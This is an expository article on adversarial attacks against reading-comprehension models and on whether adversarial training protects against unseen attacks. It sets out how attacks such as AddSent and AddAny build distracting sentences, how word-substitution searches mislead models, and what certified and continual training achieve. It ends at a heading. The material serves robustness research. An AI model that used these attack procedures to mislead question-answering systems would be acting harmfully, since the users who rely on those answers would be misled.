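# Adversarial training of reading-comprehension models and how far it protects against unseen attacks

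## Reading comprehension, adversarial examples and the claim to be tested

A reading-comprehension model is a program that answers questions about a given passage. It may mark a span in the passage, choose from several listed options, or write out an answer. Customer-support chatbots and tools that search legal or medical documents rely on this ability. In 2017 two researchers at Stanford showed that adding one sentence to the passage, harmless to a human reader, could sharply lower the score of every model they tried. An obvious response is adversarial training, in which the model is also trained on many such altered passages. But this may not protect it against alterations nobody thought to include. Liu, Liu and colleagues at Baidu, Xiamen University and Peking University argued in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) that there are too many types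 of attack to list, and that it is more effective to find and strengthen a model's weak points.

### The task and its scores

Much of the research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answered each one. The dataset has 107,785 questions, and each answer appears word for word in its paragraph.

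One of the passages describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right clause and work out that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. Another question on the same passage asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. The passage lists those five and graupel. A program could get this right without any information about what graupel is, by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking the item that the question leaves out. A shortcut is a surface pattern like this one, which predicts the right answer in the training data but does not depend on understanding the text.

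Rajpurkar and colleagues score answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. For example, if the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks only "monsoon trough", the reference has four words after "the" is removed, and the prediction has two, both of them in the reference. Precision P, the share of predicted words that are correct, is 2/2. Recall R, the share of reference words that the prediction covers, is 2/4. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), or 0.67 here, which is reported as 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. The exact match score for this answer is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. People reach 86.8 F1 on the test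 set but only 77.0 exact match, mostly because they disagree about where an answer starts and stops.

For models that choose among options, the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Some papers also call average F1 "accuracy", which can be confusing because an average F1 of 50 may mean that half the answers score 100 and the rest score 0, or that every answer scores 50.

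### AddSent and AddAny

By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that such scores greatly overstated how well the models understood language. They tested this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail even though a careful reader would still answer correctly. Researchers on image recognition can make these by adding noise too faint to see. Changes to text are visible, and even one new word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang therefore kept the original passage, question and answer, and added a sentence to the end of the passage. Their main attack, AddSent, generates that sentence in four steps. Their example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

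1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and swaps names and numbers for similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If it finds nothing to replace, it leaves the passage alone.
2. Invent a false answer of the right type. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and fixed one stock answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun of no more specific kind, for which the stock answer is "Central Park".
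3. Turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. The output is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence separately, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the true answer.

AddSent then tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, picks one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model.

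AddAny does not require grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time, trying other common words and words from the question and keeping whichever most lowers the model's expected F1 score. The result is usually gibberish. Liu and colleagues print one example that begins "theory ? absent ? week ran we absent absent". AddAny also needs more access to the model than AddSent, because it requires the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

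Jia and Liang ran AddSent against sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. None of the models had trained on the attack, and their average fell from 75.4 to 36.4 F1. Jia and Liang also ran AddAny against four of the models, and the average for those four fell to 6.7 F1. However, AddAny's gibberish was closely fitted to the model it targeted. Strings that cut the strongest of the four, a BiDAF ensemble, to 2.7 F1 left two models of a different design at around 50. AddSent sentences transferred between models much better.

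People did far better than the models. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but this overstates the drop because AddSent keeps the worst result out of as many as five versions, so any ordinary slip by a crowdworker counts against the human score. On AddOneSent, which does not have this problem, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged 46.6. When the four closely studied models made errors on AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had misled one model and found only one that could count as answering the original question.

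These figures are history. All sixteen models predate the large pretrained language models that now dominate the field, and Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, call SQuAD relatively simple and model performance on it superhuman. The weakness has shrunk more slowly than the ordinary error rate. In a student project from the University of Texas, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, measured ELECTRA-base, a small model of 110 million parameters, without any adversarial training: 85.5 exact match on SQuAD and 68.9 on AddSent. (Exact match is stricter than F1, so these do not line up with the 2017 numbers.)

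For larger models, the closest recent comparison is a multiple-choice test in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Six open-weight language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters were given a correct statement together with a true statement about a different entity, time or place, which is roughly the situation AddSent creates. The models picked the decoy answer in 0.9% of cases. This setting favours the models, because Wang and colleagues counted only questions the models could already answer from memory. When the extra statement was a false claim about what the question asked, the rate was 21.0%. But such a claim contradicts the correct statement, and a careful reader with only the two statements could not tell which to believe, so it falls outside Jia and Liang's definition of an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason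 before answering.

Edits made without hostile intent can also lower a model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs, then selected the edits that had misled smaller models. On 234 such questions, the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained the right answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Some of this drop may have come from edits that left the question without a clear correct answer, which annotators found in about one in seven edits in a related sample.

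### Two opposite faults

Jia and Liang attribute the collapse to overstability, which means keeping the same answer when a change of meaning should have changed it. In their example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" are about different people and different years, yet an overstable model treats the second as if it answered a question about the first. This also explains why the models held up better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question that may leave too little in common for the false sentence to mislead the model. Other researchers call the same fault undersensitivity. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that changes the question. It searches for a question with a different meaning to which the model gives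 the same answer with even more confidence.

Oversensitivity is the reverse, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning has not changed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, found that a version of BiDAF correctly gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km when the question ended in one question mark. With two, it answered "more than 1,050,000". Adding the second question mark turned 3% of the model's correct answers on the validation questions into wrong ones.

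Training that corrects one of these two faults may worsen the other. A model that learns to require a closer match between question and passage should be harder to distract with an added sentence, but it could also become worse at recognising a question in unfamiliar wording.

### What counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples together with ordinary ones. Researchers run an attack on passages from the training set, keep the original correct answers as the targets, and add the altered passages to the training data. In image recognition, they can run the attack again at every training step because the noise is quick to compute. Attacks on text are usually too slow for that. AddSent needs crowdworkers and AddAny needs thousands of queries to the model, so researchers often prepare a fixed set of examples beforehand with a faster version of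 the attack.

Any set of adversarial training examples leaves out some attacks, and these unseen attacks vary widely. For a model whose training included AddSent, they fall into four groups, according to how much they differ from the training examples.

1. A new example. The attack and its settings are the same and only the passage and question are new. Say the training data included the NBC sentence above. A new example would be a passage on the Super Bowl with this sentence at the end: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the right answer is still John Elway.
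2. A new variant. The procedure is the same but a surface setting differs. For a retraining test Jia and Liang made AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the passage and draws on other stock answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean.
3. A new type. A different procedure makes the same sort of change to the same part of the input. AddAny is one case, since it too adds misleading text to the passage. Liu and colleagues devised others. AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the answer with the answer words cut out. AddNegAns adds a negated statement with a false answer, in the way that "I like this book" might become "I do not like this movie".
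4. A new family. The attack alters a different part of the input, or alters it in a different way. Ribeiro and colleagues show a question in which one wrong letter, "haL" for "has", is enough to change the answer. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, reworded SQuAD questions and left the passages alone. Swapping words within the passage or renaming the people in it would also count.

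The steps on this scale are not of equal size. AddSent and AddAny both build their text largely from the words of the question, so a model that has learned to discount repeated question words may gain some protection against both. AddAnsCtx takes its words from the answer sentence instead, which puts it further from AddSent, although both belong to the same family. Distance on the scale also does not measure difficulty, since a misspelling belongs to a different family from AddSent but may do much less harm. The scale still helps in interpreting results. Success on new examples shows that the model has learned something about one procedure, but success on a new family would be much stronger evidence that it reads better.

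### Two claims in one argument

Liu and colleagues state their argument in one sentence near the end of their paper, but it contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other.

The first is that attack types cannot all be listed. Their abstract calls the types "innumerable", while their conclusion says only that listing and investigating them all is not practical. Taken literally, the claim is close to trivial, because anyone can invent another rule for writing a misleading sentence. To be interesting, it needs the unstated assumption that protection against the listed types fails to carry over to the rest. If training on three or four well-chosen types protected a model against every other type, it would hardly matter that the full list has no end. A proof that no finite set of training attacks guarantees anything about the remainder could support the claim. So could experiments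 in which models train on several types and then do no better than before on a held-out type or family. The claim would be weakened if gains on held-out types came near the gains on the training types, or if people trying to invent new attacks against a trained model kept failing.

The second claim is that "investigating their weaknesses and strengthening them is a more effective way". Results would support this claim if a weakness-based method clearly beat training on listed attacks when both started from the same model and used a similar amount of extra data. The method would have to win on attack types that neither side trained on, without getting worse at ordinary questions. A tie would undermine the claim, as would a win confined to attacks that resemble the ones the method itself produced.

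Much also depends on what "weakness" means. Liu and colleagues use the model itself to search for word sequences that mislead it, and then retrain it on them. This finds inputs on which the model fails but does not explain why it fails. "Weakness" could equally mean a particular shortcut that researchers identify and train the model not to use. Either approach might work where the other does not. A model's weaknesses may also be as hard to list as the attacks on it, in which case the first claim would hold and the second would lose its main advantage.

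## Why attacks cannot all be listed, and what theory says about unlisted ones

Arithmetic supports the claim that attacks cannot all be listed, at least if each adversarial example counts as a separate attack. AddAny adds ten words of gibberish to a passage. If each word comes from the 1,000 most common words in a standard collection of English texts, there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible strings for every passage. A computer that tested a million strings per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to try them all on one question. The actual number of strings is higher because Jia and Liang also let the search use words from the question.

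Attacks that change the question are also too numerous to list. Welbl and colleagues swap words in the question for others of the same part of speech, choosing from lists that average 2,337 words per part of speech. Swapping six words therefore gives 2,337^6, or about 1.6 × 10^20, versions of one question. At each of six steps, their search keeps the five most promising versions and tries at most 256 randomly chosen replacements for each. It therefore runs the model at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times, which covers about one version in 2 × 10^16. Even so, such searches succeeded on up to 95% of questions, although only about half of the successes in a hand-checked sample were sensible questions that should have changed the answer.

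A defender needs the model to be right on every input, because an attacker needs only one failure. If a model fails on one in a million AddAny strings, a tester who tries 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, even though 10^24 harmful strings exist. An attacker doesn't have to search at random, because AddAny uses the model's responses to choose words one position at a time. For a ten-word question, a pass over all ten positions takes only about 300 queries.

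A model can learn to handle a set of inputs too large to list. Ordinary questions are one such set, and models trained on the roughly 100,000 in SQuAD answer new ones correctly most of the time. But ordinary test questions resemble the training questions on average, whereas an attacker picks the worst case. A model can therefore be easy to defeat even if it is right on 99.9999% of a set.

### Examples and types

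Liu and colleagues wrote about types of attack, which pose a different difficulty. A researcher could quickly list every published type, but nobody can show that the list is complete. The next type might put the misleading sentence in a footnote, split it in two, or translate it into French. Many new types will be harmless, but researchers can only tell which ones matter by trying them.

A defender can avoid listing procedures by defining a single set that contains every alteration after which a careful reader would still give the original answer. By definition, this set includes all future adversarial examples. However, no program can reliably decide what belongs to it. Even AddSent, which makes only one kind of sentence, relies on crowdworkers for this. A defender who wants a set that can be applied without human judgement must therefore leave some attacks out.

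### Covering a set without listing it

The best reply to the counting argument is that a proof can cover every member of a set without listing them. For example, the fact that every even number has an even square can be proved without checking each one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), a group that included both inventors of AddSent, used this idea to protect text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their main task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace any number of words in a review, each with one of up to eight words of similar meaning. The median number of possible versions per review is 10^31, and the maximum is 10^271.

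Making the model treat similar words as identical doesn't work as a shortcut, because chains of similar words link words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that it would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including both "good" and "bad".

They used interval bound propagation instead, which calculates with ranges rather than single values. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method finds the smallest and largest value among the permitted replacements. It then works out the smallest and largest values each later step of the network could produce, up to the final score. If the worst possible final score still gives the right label, no combination of replacements can change the answer.

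A toy model reads the review "brilliant but slow", represents each adjective by one number, and ignores "but". It computes the score 2a − b, where a is the number for the first adjective and b is the number for the second. It classifies the review as positive if the score is above zero.

- "Brilliant" has the value 0.9. Its permitted replacements are "great" (0.8) and "fine" (0.5), so a lies between 0.5 and 0.9.
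- "Slow" has the value 0.4. Its permitted replacements are "gradual" (0.2) and "sluggish" (0.6), so b lies between 0.2 and 0.6.
- The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the highest is 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6.

The model therefore classifies all nine versions of the review as positive, and two calculations were enough to prove it. A review with 100 replaceable words and three options for each would have about 5 × 10^47 versions, but the method would still need only two calculations.

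A real network has many such steps. If a step computes a weighted sum with weights w and constant c, and its inputs lie between l and u, the output range is centered at w·(l + u)/2 + c and extends |w|·(u − l)/2 to either side. In the toy example, this gives 1.0 ± 0.6. If a step applies a function that never decreases, the method evaluates the function at both ends of the range.

The ranges can also include values that no word has. Suppose one word is represented as (1, 0) and its only replacement as (0, 1). The method treats the two numbers separately, and each ranges from 0 to 1, so it also allows (0, 0). If the score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5, both real words score 0.5, but the impossible point scores −0.5. The method then cannot certify the answer even though no attack exists. Jia and colleagues therefore use the method during training as well as on the finished model. They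 minimise (1 − κ) × the ordinary loss + κ × the worst-case loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model is and κ rises from zero as training proceeds. The model then learns word representations that the ranges fit more tightly.

For the best of their architectures, a small convolutional network, the results on 1,000 reviews were:

| Training | Accuracy against a search-based attack | Accuracy guaranteed against all substitutions |
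|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The model's true accuracy against the worst possible substitutions lies between the two columns, so for certified training it is known to within a point. Adding more altered copies, up to 64 per review, did not make the model highly robust. On a second task with much shorter texts, however, training on random copies did nearly as well as certified training (68.5% against 75.0% for the simplest architecture). Sampling from a set seems to work tolerably while the number of combinations is modest and to fail as that number becomes very large. Certified training also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

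So the existence of 10^31 possible examples doesn't mean that a model cannot withstand them all. But the method works only if the permitted replacements are specified in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, so it doesn't apply to AddSent. The bounds would probably be useless for AddAny too, even if it were treated as ten slots with 1,000 options each, because each range would have to be wide enough to hold 1,000 unrelated words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes similar guarantees for character substitutions, also from a set fixed in advance.

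The method also works poorly on deep networks, because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable guarantee for BERT, a pretrained language model common in reading-comprehension research. The paper's alternative method guaranteed 76.45% accuracy on the film reviews, again only against word substitutions.

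### Learning against an unknown set of changes

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a learner can guarantee when nobody can write down the set of permitted changes to an input. Each input can have any set of permitted changes, including one that only human judgement could define. The learner chooses from a fixed class of yes/no rules, and the main results assume that at least one rule in the class is right about every example and every permitted change to it. The learner is given access to an attacker instead of a description of the permitted changes.

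The most favourable case is a perfect attacker. When it receives a rule and a labelled example, it either returns a permitted alteration that the rule gets wrong or correctly confirms that there is none. Learning then works like an idealised form of adversarial training:

1. Start with some rule from the class.
2. Go through the training examples and ask the attacker for a mistake on each one.
3. Whenever the attacker finds a mistake, update the rule using the altered example and its correct label.
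4. Stop after a complete pass in which the attacker finds nothing.

Whether this procedure ever stops depends on the class of rules, specifically on its Littlestone dimension, L, the largest number of mistakes that a hostile sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner. For rules of the form "is this number above the threshold?" with 1,024 possible thresholds, a learner who always goes with the majority of the remaining thresholds rules out at least half of them with each mistake, and so makes at most ten mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, there is no limit, because each new example can be a number in the middle of the interval of remaining thresholds, labeled so that the learner's guess is wrong.

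Montasser and colleagues proved that learning from a perfect attacker is possible if and only if L is finite. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to (L + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The number of calls to the attacker is on the order of L times the number of examples. A learner can robustly learn rules with arbitrary real thresholds if it knows the permitted alterations explicitly, but not if it has only a perfect attacker.

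No attacker used in practice is perfect. If AddSent fails to mislead a model, some other sentence might still succeed. For an imperfect attacker whose method stays the same, the theorem guarantees a low error rate only against further attacks by that attacker. Montasser and colleagues note that a stronger attacker might cause far more errors in the same model. This case is the closest formal counterpart to training a model on AddSent and then attacking it with AddAny. They leave open when protection against the training attacker extends to a different one, so the theory does not settle whether protection transfers.

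Their other result gives less support to the claim that attacks have to be listed. Suppose the model stays in use, its operators discover each successful attack afterwards along with the right answer, and the model then learns from it. The total number of successful attacks can then never exceed L, whoever the attacker is and however often the method changes, even to new types or families of attack. The proof is short because a successful attack is a mistake in the learner's sequence of examples, and L already limits the number of mistakes.

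L may be too large for the guarantee to be reassuring. A yes/no network with 110 million parameters, the size of ELECTRA-base, stored at 16 bits each, has at most 2^1,760,000,000 possible settings, so the halving argument shows only that L is at most 1.76 billion. A learner that relied on halving would also have to track every setting that remained possible, which no computer could do. Montasser and colleagues concede that their methods are "perhaps not easily implementable". The guarantee also assumes that some setting of the network is right about every permitted alteration, which nobody has shown for a reading-comprehension model.

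### Attack types whose defences conflict

Even a complete list of attack types would be of limited use if protecting a model against one type undid its protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple classification problem in which this happens. The example below fills in some numbers.

The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label plus zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A spread-out attack may shift every feature by up to 0.06. A concentrated attack may change the features by a total of 2, and can apply all of that change to a single feature.

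A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from the spread-out attack, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, but the concentrated attack can make that change and defeat it. Another classifier adds up the weak features. When the label is +1, their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. The concentrated attack can move this sum by only 2, but the spread-out attack moves it by 600, to an average of −300, which makes the classifier nearly always wrong.

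Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this problem, however it combines the features, has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. They proved nearly the same for the spread-out attack paired with small rotations and shifts of an image. They caution that their problem is much simpler than real data, so these results may not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

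The conflict was much milder on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A model trained only on the spread-out attack scored 71.0% against that attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more damaging of the two attacks for each picture. Training on both attacks raised the second figure to 61.1%. It could have reached 66.2% if the two defences had not interfered with each other. Interference therefore lowered the score by about five points, far less than the roughly 45 points lost by leaving the concentrated attack out of training.

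The same experiments show that combining listed attacks can create new types. A model trained on both spread-out noise and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of them for each picture, but 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker doses of both. Mixing the two kinds of noise lowered the score less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A defender who lists every basic operation may therefore still have to consider their combinations, though some matter more than others.

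In reading comprehension, the fixes for overstability and oversensitivity could conflict in a similar way. No classifier can succeed on the constructed problem, but people avoid both faults reasonably well when they read, so any conflict in reading comprehension must come from the models and how they learn, not from the task itself.

### Image classifiers facing attacks they were not trained on

Researchers have measured whether protection transfers most systematically with images. In an early example, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on photographs of 100 kinds of object and tested them on six attacks. One was a form of noise. The others warped the picture, distorted it as JPEG compression does, or covered it with simulated fog, snow or a textured pattern. In the terms used here for text, most of these are new families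 relative to noise.

Their score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy they could reach by training on that same attack. A score of 100 would mean the model did as well without having seen the attack. Averaged over the six attacks, the scores were:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 14.0 |
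| Spread-out noise, moderate | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| Spread-out noise, strongest | 70.8% | 31.8 |
| Noise limited by its overall (Euclidean) size | 76.8% | 50.7 |
| Both kinds of noise together | 68.4% | 50.9 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences offer little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but their results look somewhat better than that. Models trained directly on an attack typically scored above 80 against it, so training on the best kind of noise achieved about half of the possible gain. It clearly improved scores on every attack except fog. However, adding a second kind of noise brought almost no further gain, which suggests that training on a longer list of attacks is not a promising route to general protection.

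In the two rows for spread-out noise, the model's score on the training attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1 as that attack grew stronger, while its score on the unseen attacks fell by more than ten points. Testing only on the training attack would have shown the improvement and missed the fall. Part of the fall may reflect a general loss of ability, since accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped by 13 points too. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training on warped images also transferred poorly to other attacks and sometimes made the model more vulnerable to them.

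Methods that use no adversarial examples also helped a little. Training on random mixtures of ordinary image edits raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Better training in general can evidently provide some protection against unseen attacks.

More recent work has improved on these results but has not closed the gap. Protection transfers most easily when only the attack's search procedure changes. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a defence trained against one standard algorithm for finding harmful noise and tested against a stronger collection of algorithms, a new type of attack within the same family. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 60.1%. The test also seems to have used pictures crafted against the original, undefended model. If so, an attacker who targeted the defended model might do better.

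How well protection transfers to unseen attacks also depends on the model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 training configurations, all using only spread-out noise, and tests the resulting models on other kinds of noise and on everyday damage such as blur and snow. Robustness to these unseen changes varied considerably with the network's design, its earlier training and the loss function. Convolutional networks first trained on large labelled datasets often did best. When protection fails to transfer in one experiment, the model may therefore be as much the cause as the pair of attacks.

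Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, give a mathematical reason why transfer might occur. Before it picks a label, a classifier computes a raw score for each option. For each picture, take the furthest that an attack can move these scores, and average this distance over many pictures. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is, with high probability, at most

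M × (average distance under attack 1 + average distance under attack 2) + D,

where M depends on how sharply the loss responds to the scores and D shrinks as the number of pictures grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model must do about equally well against both.

This suggests training the model to keep its scores steady under the attacks the defender already knows. But the formula also contains the distance under the unseen attack, which the defender can't measure or directly reduce. Whether steadiness under one attack brings steadiness under another again has to be tested by experiment. Dai and colleagues tested over 100 combinations of 12 attack types and found that training for steadiness often helped. In one sequence of noise, warping and recolouring, the extra training term improved accuracy against the worst of the three by 5.48%.

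They also aim for less than complete protection. They assume that new types of attack will keep appearing, accept weaker performance for a limited time after each one, and then require the model to recover without losing its earlier defences. The last requirement is hard to meet because training only on the newest attack weakens protection against the old ones. This approach has much in common with the theorem on learning from successful attacks but lacks its guarantee. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) surveys the wider field, covering training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger models and combinations of models, and describes the gains from all of them as limited.

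### How much of this applies to text

The counting argument applies fully to text, and so does the point that nobody can prove a list of attack types complete. The theorems of Montasser and colleagues also apply, because they hold for any kind of input. However, they concern yes/no decisions, so they would have to be extended to cover a model that marks spans in a passage.

The image scores are a poor guide to how reading-comprehension models will perform. Noise, warping and fog all change the same grid of pixels, so a model that responds less to small pixel changes may resist several of them at once. An added sentence and a reworded question have much less in common, because they alter different parts of the input and there is no agreed measure of which change is larger. Training on text also commonly uses a fixed set of attacks, which further limits transfer. Transfer between families of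 attacks will therefore probably be weaker than for images, though AddSent and AddAny are similar enough that transfer within a family could still be strong.

Nobody can list all attacks, as Liu and colleagues say, but training on a few types may still protect against others. Certified training shows that a model can withstand 10^31 examples that nobody listed, and Kang and colleagues' classifiers became substantially more robust to attacks that were not used in training. However, a few types may not be enough, since stronger training on one attack sometimes reduced robustness to others. The outcome depends on how much protection transfers from the attacks used in training to the rest, and only experiments on text can measure this for reading comprehension.

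## Experiments that change details of the attack used in training

After testing a model on new examples of the attack used in training, the smallest further change is to test it on a variant of that attack. If the model has learned to tell whether a sentence answers the question, moving the added false sentence from the end of the passage to the start should make little difference, because its position doesn't affect its relevance.

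### Retraining BiDAF on AddSent

Jia and Liang included such a test in their 2017 paper. They ran only the automatic steps of AddSent, without the crowdworkers, and put the raw sentence at the end of each training passage. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the altered and original passages together, and another on the originals alone. They then tested both on AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start and uses other stock answers. The F1 scores were:

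| Test | Trained on ordinary passages | Trained on ordinary and AddSent passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Adversarial training recovered 87% of the points lost to AddSent, but only 12% of those lost to its variant AddSentMod. The model without adversarial training did about equally badly on both, so the variant is not harder in itself.

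Jia and Liang infer that the retrained model had learned two shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the false answers that AddSent usually proposes, such as Jeff Dean. The model probably didn't ignore every last sentence, because some ordinary passages have the answer there and its score on ordinary passages fell by only 0.7 points. It may have learned to ignore a last sentence only when that sentence closely resembled the question.

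Models easily learn to rely on an answer's position, even without an attack. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) describes models trained only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. They became biased towards that position, and shuffling the sentences in the training passages recovered most of the lost performance.

Because Jia and Liang changed the position and the false answers at the same time, their test cannot show how much each shortcut mattered.

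### Randomising the position and the false answer

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two. They used a stronger model, a version of BiDAF with word representations from a pretrained language model called ELMo. They also devised AddSentDiverse, which builds its sentences as AddSent does, except in two respects:

1. The false answer varies. Instead of using a stock answer, AddSentDiverse picks a random answer of the right type from all the answers in the SQuAD training set.
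2. The position varies. AddSentDiverse inserts the sentence at a random point in the passage.

Random insertion works because a model can learn almost nothing from the position of the correct answer. If the false sentence always comes last, the last sentence of an altered passage never contains the correct answer, and a model can exploit this. With random insertion, the positions of the sentence containing the correct answer are distributed nearly as they are in ordinary SQuAD passages, whether counted from the start or the end.

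Wang and Bansal made adversarial examples 20% of the training data. Two of their tests have not come up so far: AddSentPrepend only moves the AddSent sentence to the start, and AddSentRandom puts it in a random place. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Unaltered | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
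| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent lost 27.6 points when the distractor sentence was moved to the start of the passage, and another 5.1 when the fixed set of false answers was changed as well, so most of the drop came from its reliance on the sentence's position. In a separate comparison, a model trained with a fixed set of false answers lost 3.7 points when the test used different ones, while a model trained with varied answers lost 0.4.

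The model trained on the more varied AddSentDiverse scored slightly lower on AddSent than the model trained on AddSent, by 2.6 points. A researcher who tested only on AddSent would therefore have preferred the AddSent training set, even though it failed on every other test.

The 77.06 on AddSentMod is limited evidence of protection against unseen attacks, however, because AddSentDiverse already puts false sentences at the start of some training passages and uses a very wide range of false answers. For the model trained on AddSentDiverse, AddSentMod is little more than a set of new examples, although it is a new variant for the model trained on AddSent. The score shows that one model can handle a whole range of settings, but not how it performs outside that range.

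Another of Wang and Bansal's experiments comes closer to answering that. They made four training sets that differed only in where the false sentence went, and tested the resulting models with the sentence at each end of the passage:

| Position in training | F1 with the sentence at the end | F1 with the sentence at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
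| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Training with false sentences at one end of the passage gave much weaker protection when they appeared at the other end. But the model trained with false sentences in the middle did well at both ends, only two or three points behind the model trained on random positions, so its protection transferred to positions absent from its training.

Wang and Bansal explain the pattern by assuming that a model can learn a sentence's position by counting from the front or the back of the passage. For each sentence, they add the probability that a false sentence in the training data is that far from the front to the probability that one is that far from the back. The higher the total, the more likely the model should be to ignore the sentence. If false sentences always come last in training, the last position has a very high total. The totals are more even when false sentences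 always go in the middle, because the middle is the third sentence in a passage of five but the fourth in a passage of seven.

They tested this account on two more training sets. In the first, the false sentence was always third in the passage, and they expected slightly better protection at the end of the passage than at the start. The scores were 75.47 at the end and 72.79 at the start. In the second, it was always sixth, which is at or near the end of a typical passage, and they expected a much larger difference. The scores were 77.73 at the end and 64.42 at the start. One can therefore predict from the training data where protection will be weak, provided that somebody has thought of the relevant setting.

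### Synonyms, antonyms and the remaining errors

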